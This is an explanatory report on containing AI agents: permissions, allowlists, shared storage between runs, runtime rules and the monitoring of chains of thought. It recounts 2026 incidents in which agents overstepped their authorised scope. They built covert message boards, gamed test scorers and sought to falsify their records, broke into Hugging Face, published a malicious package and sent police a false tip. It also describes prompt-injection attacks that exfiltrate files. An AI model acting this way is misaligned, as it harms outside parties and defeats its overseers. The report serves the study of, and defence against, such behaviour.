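Parkinson and colleagues point out that after an owner withdraws an agent's permission to read a file, information from the file stays in the agent's context, the text from which the model works. The danger is greater if the agent has private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out, a combination security writers call the "lethal trifecta". The strangers' text may contain instructions, and an agent that follows them may send the private data out. An attack through material that a model reads is called a prompt injection.

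Credentials often give an AI system more access than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep their projects in repositories. One common kind of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. In a reported attack on such a setup, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this, but it would not have let the agent repair the code if the user asked for that next.

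Network services can store files, send messages and run programs as well as provide information. Their operators can also change them. Anthropic contrasts a tool installed on the user's own machine, where the user can read the code and stay on one version, with a remote tool that may behave differently the day after a company approves it.

An agent that can spend money can easily get almost anything that is for sale. With a payment card, it can rent computers, open accounts or hire a person without exploiting any flaw. People already let agents handle money, and Pirch and colleagues mention stock trades among the tasks people delegate. A prepaid card with a small balance would limit the direct loss fairly well, but not the harm that a cheap purchase could do.

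Computing time and reasoning budget, the amount of reasoning a model may do before it has to stop, mostly affect how far an agent gets along routes that already exist. On May 8, 2026, an OpenAI agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download. OpenAI says it had not meant to set an impossible task, and that the agent reasoned for an extended period before trying to get online through the package service. The attempt failed. An agent with a smaller budget might have given up earlier, though one case can't establish that. Raftari proposes that large reasoning budgets and large numbers of parallel agents should require approval based on the task's risk, because both widen the search for a way through. How much they widen it is an open question in Raftari's research programme.

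Stored memory lets one session affect the next. Many agents now keep notes about their users, instruction files for each project and working folders for scheduled jobs. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction saved in any of these will load again each time the agent starts. Deleting the sandbox after a session doesn't remove the instruction if the memory is stored outside the sandbox.

An agent's reach includes whatever other agents can do on its behalf. Parisel gives the example of an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. A review of the agent's own permissions could easily miss this. Parisel also assumes that any two agents that can communicate can influence each other, because an agent that takes on a task sends back results, which may contain instructions. Developers sometimes protect the main agent by having a helper agent read untrusted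 pages and pass on only the facts. Anthropic sees a risk here too, since the main agent may trust the helper's report more than it would have trusted the page.

People hold credentials, approve requests and run commands, so a map of what a contained system can reach should include them. How hard it is for the system to act through a person depends on that person's workload and habits. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often while it worked. They had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which works only if they notice it in time.

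### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic came to treat allowlist entries as grants of capability after a problem with Claude Cowork. The product can't work without Anthropic's servers, so the allowlist had to include them. Someone outside the company then reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could instruct Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter let the upload through because it was going to an approved address.

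Nothing in the sandbox had malfunctioned. The engineers had treated the address as a single destination, but approving it allowed uploads to any customer's account there, not just the user's own.

Anthropic's fix kept the address on the list but added a filter that accepts only requests tied to the user's own session. The filter has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. This kind of misuse is also hard to find afterwards, since the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

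An engineer reviewing an allowlist should therefore ask what an agent can do at each address, with whose account, and who can see the result. The package registry that supplied the charting library might stay on the list for downloads but not for uploads. Zhou and Zhang survey several tools that enforce such distinctions. One, AC4A, links each operation in an application to the permission it requires, and another, ceLLMate, checks each request that a browser makes. For these tools to work, someone has to describe accurately what each request does and revise the description when the service changes, which is probably why many allowlists still list only addresses.

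### Storage that joins separate runs

A developer can seal each run in its own sandbox and still connect the runs by giving them a shared place to write. Parisel's map has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read and the potential influence exceeds a threshold the company sets. The arrow marks possible influence, whether or not any has occurred.

OpenAI says it meant to keep its agents isolated from one another in most training and testing. But the agents shared the package service and a credential for it, and in May they began using these to build a message board. The agent that left the first note was missing a file and had reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it. OpenAI took the compromised service offline in early July, but agents built a new board after testing resumed. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent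 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the new board in the week ending July 13.

Shared storage weakens any limits that differ between runs. OpenAI set network access by the kind of work, so some runs had no internet access while others could view web pages through a controlled service. If both kinds of run can use the same storage, a run without internet access can leave a request there for a run that has it. Each run may then effectively reach whatever the other can and will fetch for it.

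A store can also carry methods from one run to a later one. In the invented example, an agent of skill 6 might find the route to the internet and write down the steps. If following them has a difficulty of 2, an agent of skill 4 can reach all six resources instead of the three it could reach without them. A developer who tests each agent with an empty store will underestimate what the later agents can do.

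Raftari concludes that reviewers should examine any writable state shared between runs as closely as they would a channel built for agents to communicate. The remedies include separate credentials for each run, read-only copies of software packages and storage that disappears when the run ends. These are somewhat less convenient than shared storage, which saves each run from fetching or computing the same things again. They also depend on finding every writable place. Raftari lists file names, caches and error messages among the places that can serve as memory between runs. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work on July 5 and 6, but on July 8 agents found another way to leave messages in the package service.

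### Rules for permissions, sequences and tasks

Ordinary access control checks each request separately. A company might grant permissions by role, so that every accountant can open the accounts, or decide each request by the attributes of the user, the file and the circumstances. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that even the more flexible, attribute-based rules cannot limit what an agent assembles from individually permitted accesses, because they treat every decision independently. For example, if one rule allows an agent to read the customer database and another allows it to send email, the agent can email the database to a stranger.

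*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes rules that apply to an agent's whole path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken. Before each step, a program evaluates every rule using the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed step and a shared record of what other agents have done. Each rule returns the probability that the step would break it. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the rules ignore the path and the shared record and return only 0 or 1.

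One of their rules concerns data leaks. If the most sensitive data an agent has read rates 6 out of 10, a proposed message to an outsider scores 0.6. The message would score 0 if the agent had not yet read anything sensitive. The program combines the scores of several rules by multiplying the chances that each one is not broken and subtracting the result from 1. With a second rule at 0.5, the total is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8. This formula treats the rules as independent. If both respond to the same possible leak, the true probability that at least one is broken could be as low as 0.6. The formula also treats the 0.6 as a probability, although it is a sensitivity rating.

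Kaptein and colleagues propose a shared record that helps when no single agent has broken a rule. Banks, for example, separate staff who know about pending deals from staff who trade shares. An agent on the advisory side might read about a deal and then delegate a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a check that covers both can find the breach. The proposal is a conceptual framework, with no experiments to show how often such rules would stop harmful sequences of actions or block useful ones.

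Parkinson and colleagues propose a simpler rule based on a similar idea. A session may involve any two of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending data or changing things outside, but never all three. Because the session keeps its history, an agent that has read both untrusted text and private code can't publish anything later in that session, even after its permission to read the code has expired. Within this limit, the agent can borrow extra permissions for limited periods, and each permission uses up part of a budget. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, and so do permissions borrowed when the session is closer to the forbidden combination. A session that already involves one of the three properties uses 1.5 times the basic amount, and a session with two uses 3 times.

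In their simulated attack, an injected instruction tells an agent to gather private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private repositories, but the ceiling blocks publication. When the budget can't cover a ninth, the owner receives one request, which grows to cover 22 private repositories, for a task that was supposed to summarise some public issues. This is much easier to recognise as wrong than 22 separate prompts. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the design, so the simulation doesn't show how well it would work in practice. The budget limits how much extra access an agent holds and for how long, but a leak can take seconds. The ceiling also restricts honest developers, who would need an exception to move private code into a public project if their agent had read untrusted text.

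Other designs fit permissions to the task before the agent starts. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent that made at least 15 tools available in every session, although summarising a document used only one. Their system, AgentWarden, sorts each session into one of six task types, including a cautious "unknown" type, and provides only the tools for that type. For summaries, it removed 73% of the tools, including those that run commands or start other agents.

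AgentWarden did much less against prompt injection. Sidik and Rokach tested it on 949 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the material an agent reads contains malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded in 90.3% of cases without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it, while success on ordinary tasks fell by one percentage point. The researchers explain that AgentWarden controls which tools an agent calls, but these attacks work through the text that permitted tools return. A shorter tool list reduces granted reach, but the remaining tools may be enough for the attacker. For example, an agent whose job requires reading and sending email can still leak data by email.

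Sidik and Rokach also argue that an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't know about. That seems too hopeful for a capable model, which might guess that the tool exists or find it by looking around. But their system also blocks the removed tools outside the model, and only this block counts as containment.

Fitting permissions to a task is difficult because a task can be done in several ways. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the user's machine or send them to an outside service, which discloses them to another company. A system could choose permissions after the agent proposes a plan, but the agent may revise the plan when it sees the first results. Permissions can also go out of date during the work. A helper agent may continue a job after the main agent has changed its plan, or a copy of a file may remain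 after its owner has withdrawn access.

These approaches would work best together. Permissions fitted to the task limit where an agent can start, and rules on sequences limit what it can combine. But both depend on every action passing through the program that checks it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to write and run code might bypass the check by calling a service directly. Parkinson and colleagues call complete coverage their most demanding assumption, since a system that issues permissions can measure only what it has issued. Both approaches still need a sandbox to force the agent's traffic through the checking program.

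### What a regulator could list, cap or inspect

Raftari proposes an authorisation record for every high-risk test, listing the model and its version, the approved targets, the tools and credentials, the network routes, the duration, the budget and the people responsible. Raftari intends the record for developers and test suppliers, but a regulator could also ask for it.

| Resource | List | Cap | Inspect |
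|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Folders and databases the agent may open | Amount or sensitivity | Access logs |
| Credentials | Those the developer issued, but not those exposed elsewhere | Scope and lifetime | The issuer's records |
| Network services | Addresses and the functions permitted at each | Number and type of requests | Connection tests from inside the sandbox |
| Money | Accounts and payment cards | Spending | Statements |
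| Computing time and reasoning budget | Machines and models assigned to the test | Hours, amount of reasoning, number of parallel agents | Usage records |
| Stored memory | Known storage that outlasts a run | Size, or how long it lasts | Its contents |
| Other agents | Agents and their official channels | Number running at once | Messages and shared files |
| People | Staff with a formal role in the test | Hardly at all | Approval records |

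Computing time and money are the easiest to cap because they are already measured. These caps would be crude, because a long run may be harmless and an agent with the wrong credential can do serious damage quickly. Limits on credentials and network functions would match the risk more closely, but an inspector would have to understand each service well enough to tell which functions matter.

The table mostly describes granted reach. To test effective reach, a regulator could ask the developer for its map and have a capable model try to follow the arrows in a closed copy of the environment, with invented credentials and decoy companies. The result would apply only at that model's skill level. In the invented example, a test at skill 5 would find three reachable resources but miss the outside company, so the regulator would need to repeat the test for each more capable model.

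## What models work out inside a sandbox

A sandbox limits what an agent can do and what information reaches it, but not the conclusions the agent draws from the information it has. An engineer can block an address, remove a credential or hide a file, but no setting prevents the agent from noticing that a task has no solution, guessing who wrote the test, or deciding that the network around it is fake. These conclusions affect what the agent tries next, and they can do as much damage when they are wrong as when they are right.

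Models can work out some things from the task itself. On May 13, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training couldn't find a file it needed. According to OpenAI, the agent reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and looked there, using a credential someone had left exposed. Two months later, other agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Agents can also learn about a sandbox from its tools. The package service kept copies of what agents had downloaded, and Greenblatt reports that some agents worked out from these copies that others were running at the same time. When their containers crashed and restarted, agents blamed a shortage of memory, dropped that theory when it didn't fit later crashes, and tried to predict the next wave of crashes from the timing of earlier ones. One agent persuaded others to hurry their plans because of such a prediction, which turned out to be wrong.

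Training leaves a model with expectations about how tests work. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Some of its training tasks had mentioned one, and the model had carried the idea over to the rest. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this habit and a related one. A tighter sandbox would not have helped, because the expectation was in the model's weights.

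### Persistence at a blocked task

ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a flag. According to Greenblatt, the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. This wasn't deliberate, as it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable.

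OpenAI's own evaluations include 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agent that started the main board in July had correctly worked out that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the faulty code's output. It then asked other agents for ideas.

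OpenAI also found that agents using more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. This is some evidence that larger reasoning budgets increase risk, though agents that run longer also have more time to find an existing board.

Anthropic's internal research model similarly worked on its exercise as intended for about 470 actions and turned to the public internet only after its target machine had shut down. But a blocked task can't explain every case, since Mythos 5 was online almost from the start of its exercise.

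### Reward hacking and the imagined scorer

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI found examples in the training of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that offered no way to set one, so it took administrator control of its environment and changed the time there.

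Both agents received a reward. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, so it strengthened the habit of looking for ways around restrictions. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to its research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as the run went on.

A rising trend doesn't prove that the rewards caused it. Anthropic ran a more direct test by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to more serious misconduct. But the researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, and another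 language model made up the result of every action in the simulations.

The fullest account of the reward hacking in July comes from an outside investigation. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action), and a copy of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this board in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

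Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They didn't simply hand these flags in, because they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, including ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

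But OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was a search for details of this nonexistent check.

The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly because they were interested in the scorer, and less because they wanted to steal answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts are easy to reconcile, because most agents were interested in both and a record of an earlier attempt could serve either purpose.

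The percentages are rough because AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators write that they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions.

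Some agents gave up their own chances of a good score by running experiments that crashed or ended their runs, so that others could learn from the results. An agent that cares only about its own reward would not do this. OpenAI thinks the models learned to cooperate during training that had them work together through an official tool, then carried the habit over to unapproved channels.

### Treating a real target as simulated

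Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it notices a test, which would make the results too favourable. In Anthropic's incidents, the models correctly recognised that they were in a test but wrongly concluded that everything they could reach was part of the test.

Anthropic found that in the Mythos 5 run, the model's reasoning treated the results of its actions as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were real 27% of the time. The model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. Anthropic then showed the same results, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged that 79% probably did.

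This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the copies had to answer a direct question while the original model could skip it. But the original often did answer the question, and nearly always chose the answer that let it continue. Anthropic first called this motivated reasoning and later biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was doing.

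To test whether the model's stated belief was driving its behaviour, the researchers restarted the run from just before the model committed to uploading a malicious package and edited the evidence to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. The model stopped using its original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

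The internal research model was more careful, using about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to test whether the internet was real. It found genuine security certificates, but some replies seemed too fast to have come from far away. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

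Anthropic accepts that the testers contributed to this error by telling both models that they had no internet access. Given that instruction, a simulation was a reasonable first explanation for a working connection. But the instruction doesn't excuse Mythos 5 for keeping to that explanation through well over a thousand further actions.

Evaluation awareness also makes it harder to measure whether newer models are safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The 30% rate might therefore overstate how often they would harm real systems, or it might show how often they would repeat Mythos 5's mistake of treating a real system as simulated.

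### Recognising a limit

OpenAI's agents were not confused about what they were allowed to do. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified flaw, and Greenblatt quotes an agent reasoning that the user had authorised the target server but not Hugging Face's systems. The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Still, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined it. One of them explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

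A few agents held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it kept using its stolen credentials. A third wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset and asked the board for permission. An agent on the board refused because this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the email was apparently never sent. So the models could recognise a limit and keep to it, but they rarely did so with the attack itself.

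No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. These agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and they didn't look for one. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, which left the decision to other agents that were breaking the same rules.

Anthropic's internal research model stopped after it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement that the situation was real into its reasoning.

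The 5.5% is more reassuring if each decision to continue is independent of the last. In that case, the model has about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). The chance could be much lower if a model that has continued once tends to keep continuing. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and a model can do a great deal of damage in 100 actions either way.

Gemini reportedly stopped three times, but only after it had entered the organisations' systems. Raftari treats these stops as evidence that a model can recognise its surroundings, but argues that stopping afterwards can't replace checking that the model is authorised before it acts.

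Opus 4.7 recognised early that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the model could reach the website. When Anthropic added clues to the transcript suggesting that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

An explicit instruction works best when the model has just received it. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that its task did not name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 55% with one step in between, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A rule given at the start of a run of 1,800 actions may therefore have little effect by the end, though Anthropic did not test a gap that long.

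### Bad aims, bad tasks or honest mistakes

The models in these cases may have misaligned aims, may have pursued ordinary goals under badly designed tasks, or may have misunderstood what was in scope. Different explanations fit different cases, and each calls for a different remedy.

An honest mistake is a fairly good explanation for what Opus 4.7 did, because none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope, and the model's behaviour changed when it learned more about authorisation. It should still have checked before attacking a company it knew was real. The same explanation is a poor one for the OpenAI agents, which wrote that they were going out of scope and did so anyway.

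Bad task design explains much of the OpenAI case, including why the unsolved tasks dominated the message board and why the agents went after a scorer rather than something like money. Anthropic likewise found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercises they had been set. But while an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look elsewhere, it doesn't force the agent to break into another company, and a person given such a task would usually see that a break-in wasn't allowed.

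The case for misaligned aims is that several models knew, or had good reason to know, that they might harm outsiders, but put finishing the task first. This explanation doesn't require a secret plan or hostility. The OpenAI agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people, which counts against the more alarming versions of it. These models also didn't obviously have laxer safety training than others. Anthropic noted in July that the models in its incidents had received their normal safety training and lacked only the filters and monitoring it adds to released products.

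Misaligned aims and bad task design partly overlap as explanations. A model repeatedly trained on tasks it can pass only by cheating may learn to put its score above other people's property, and fixing the next task won't remove that preference. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for defects, so models often had the opportunity to learn it.

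The best way to tell the explanations apart is to change one thing and run the model again. If a model made an honest error, correcting its belief should change its behaviour. Opus 4.7 passed this test reasonably well, but Mythos 5 mostly failed it until the evidence was unmistakable. To test for bad task design, researchers could give the same agents solvable tasks with a clearly stated scope. If the agents still broke into other systems, bad task design could not be the cause.

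The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope of METR's investigation at OpenAI. They will be hard to answer now, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model that carried out most of the attack. According to Greenblatt, even OpenAI's researchers can't query it, so nobody can run replays like Anthropic's.

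### Permission to give up

An agent that can't finish its task needs an acceptable way to end it. Raftari suggests letting it decline, report that it is blocked, ask for help or stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

Anthropic changed the instructions for its internal research model so that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid reason. In replays from the moment it found that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

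This is encouraging, especially since the same model rarely stopped on its own later in the run. But the evidence comes from one run of one model, and the drop from 100% to 40% suggests that an exit works less well once the model has started looking for alternatives. Anthropic's experiment also doesn't show how often a model would use the exit to avoid tasks that were merely difficult. Developers want agents to persist with difficult tasks, and OpenAI describes persistence as crucial for complex work.

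The promise that giving up carries no penalty probably matters as well. If giving up in training earns no reward and cheating sometimes earns full reward, training will favour cheating whatever the model is told. Developers would have to reward models for accurately reporting that a task is impossible, which requires knowing which tasks are impossible. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before a test that the challenge can be solved in principle.

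It also asks them to state the permitted targets and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and it would give the model a reason to think that the internet it has found is fake.

In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave models the system prompt (standing instructions) and surrounding software from its commercial products, which encourage models to stay within bounds. This reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

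Even with a reduction of that size, a sandbox would still be needed. Of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would remain. A single agent found both the first working credentials and a way to get private data out of Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of others joined in after it shared what it knew.

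## How much of the reasoning overseers can see

OpenAI's agents wrote out their plans for the attack on Hugging Face as they went, but OpenAI was not yet running a monitor that would have read those plans. On July 19, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to the intrusion, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

An overseer, whether a person or a program, can observe an agent's chain of thought, its activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text), its tool calls and its effects on other systems.

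| What to observe | What it can show | What it can't show | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Plans, guesses and reasons, often before the agent acts | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down | The developer; customers often get only a summary |
| Internal activations | Signs of something the text omits, such as a suspicion that this is a test | A readable account of the plan | Whoever holds the model's weights |
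| Tool calls | The exact commands and requests the agent issued | The reason for them, or everything that happened at the other end | The developer, or the company running the agent |
| Effects on other systems | The actual damage | Which agent caused it, or whether an agent did | The owner of those systems |

Different organizations often hold the logs of what agents did and the records of their reasoning. Hugging Face had logs of the intrusion but couldn't tell whose agents had caused it, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but learned of the damage late.

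Tool calls are the most complete record of the four because the runtime has to carry out each one, but they are getting harder to read. Anthropic notes that as agents write more ambitious commands, users find it harder to notice when the work has gone off track.

Researchers read activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained on examples to recognise a pattern. A probe detects only the kind of pattern it was trained on. Developers rarely need to store activations, since anyone with the weights and the transcript can recompute them. Recomputing them is no longer practical for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has encrypted the model.

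### The case for reading chains of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a large group from several developers and research institutes, makes the best-known argument for monitoring chains of thought. Current models put each token through a fixed number of internal steps, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text, which the model reads back as it writes. If a harmful plan requires a calculation that long, some of it should appear where a monitor can read it. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but training could change this habit.

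The argument holds only if the harmful act is difficult enough to need written reasoning. It also requires that words keep their ordinary meanings, which they might lose if training rewards only results. Developers must avoid rewarding chains of thought for looking harmless, since that could change the text without changing the behaviour. Models must also keep reasoning in text, although some proposed designs would do more of the reasoning in activations.

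A readable chain of thought may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) say in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that the benefits of visible reasoning depend on whether it is faithful. They cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that models often used a hint without mentioning it.

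The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence that monitoring a model's reasoning is useful than that the reasoning is faithful. OpenAI's agents wrote that they were going out of scope. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, but Anthropic's replays showed that this stated belief explained little of its behaviour. A monitor could still have caught that run, because monitorability requires only that the model's text and actions help predict or detect what it does, even if its stated reasons are wrong.

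### OpenAI's plan, and a weaker signal

OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for some time, but mainly when its own staff used models for coding. It paid less attention to research workloads, including the tests that led to the intrusion. The company now aims to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools. Its monitors check the available reasoning, the tool actions and the order of events for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or sabotage. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

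A thirty-minute response would have been fast enough to help at Hugging Face, where the agents took hours to move from one worker to several clusters. It would have helped less with the package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI, which 15 systems installed within about an hour. The thirty minutes are also counted only from when the monitor notices something.

OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made this judgement after it knew what to look for.

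In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The company is extending its monitors while the signal they rely on gets weaker. Even a modest decline can matter, since a monitor that went from catching 95% of harmful runs to catching 80% would miss four times as many.

The resulting harm depends on how many runs it takes to cause the damage. With hundreds of agents, even the weaker monitor would almost certainly catch some of them, unless they all wrote in the same uninformative way. The monitor would be a worse safeguard against damage that a single run can do.

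### Behaviour spread over many runs

A monitor that reads one run at a time can miss what many runs do together. The first note that an OpenAI agent left in the package service in May was not alarming by itself. It became important because other agents later found it and added their own notes.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the package service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. Nobody had connected the alerts OpenAI already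 had, so more alerts would not have fixed this.

Counting unusual events across many runs can reveal a problem that no single transcript shows. Suppose 2% of innocent runs leave an odd file in shared storage. Among 1,000 runs, a developer should expect about 20 such files, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98). If 60 runs leave one, the count is about nine standard deviations too high, even if each file looks innocent. This assumes the runs are independent. One broken task given to many agents could produce the same excess, which a developer would also want to know about.

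A steady overall rate can also hide a rise in serious cases. OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to its research model. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same throughout, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

Overseers can also follow information between agents by marking it. After the exercise in which an employee pasted a malicious prompt into Claude, Anthropic's staff discussed the working prompt in an internal chat. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread that would let them notice if an agent picked it up.

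The number of transcripts also makes oversight harder. According to The Next Web, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find its four cybersecurity incidents. At that volume, a monitor that wrongly flagged one innocent transcript in 100,000 would raise about 4,800 false alarms. People can't carefully read that many transcripts, so other models have to do most of the sorting, and overseers have to decide how far to trust those models.

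### Isolation that hides the agent

Strong isolation can make an agent harder to monitor, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork. The virtual machine around it kept Claude away from the user's other files, but it also kept corporate security teams from seeing what Claude was doing. Their security software could detect only that a hypervisor was running.

Anthropic acknowledges that the logs it offers administrators after the fact are not live monitoring. An administrator who collected logs once a day could have seen nothing of the agents' advance through Hugging Face's clusters until it was over, because it took less than 13 hours.

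Anthropic gave up some isolation to gain visibility in another part of the product. It had been running local connectors, the programs that link Claude to other software on the user's computer, inside the virtual machine. This made them harder to audit, and some could not work because they needed programs outside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved the connectors out and let administrators decide which ones to allow.

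Overseers can avoid part of the conflict by watching the boundary. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through intermediary programs that can inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it. A small, fast model can do this inspection, though this adds some delay. But a monitor at the boundary detects only what crosses it, so it would miss an agent deleting files in its own workspace. OpenAI is adding sensors on the machines that host its sandboxes as well as monitoring their network traffic, which should cover more of this gap.

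Feng and colleagues suggest that products should display the condition of their sandboxes, such as a sandbox's age and any evidence that activity has leaked out of it. Many of the 22 agent systems they examined showed users that a sandbox existed, but not whether it was still working. The researchers admit that nobody yet knows which measures to use, and that a bad one could make a broken sandbox look sound.

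### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a police page about the homicide, it filled in the tip form, saying it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect.

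The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) disclosed the case and several others.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
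| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
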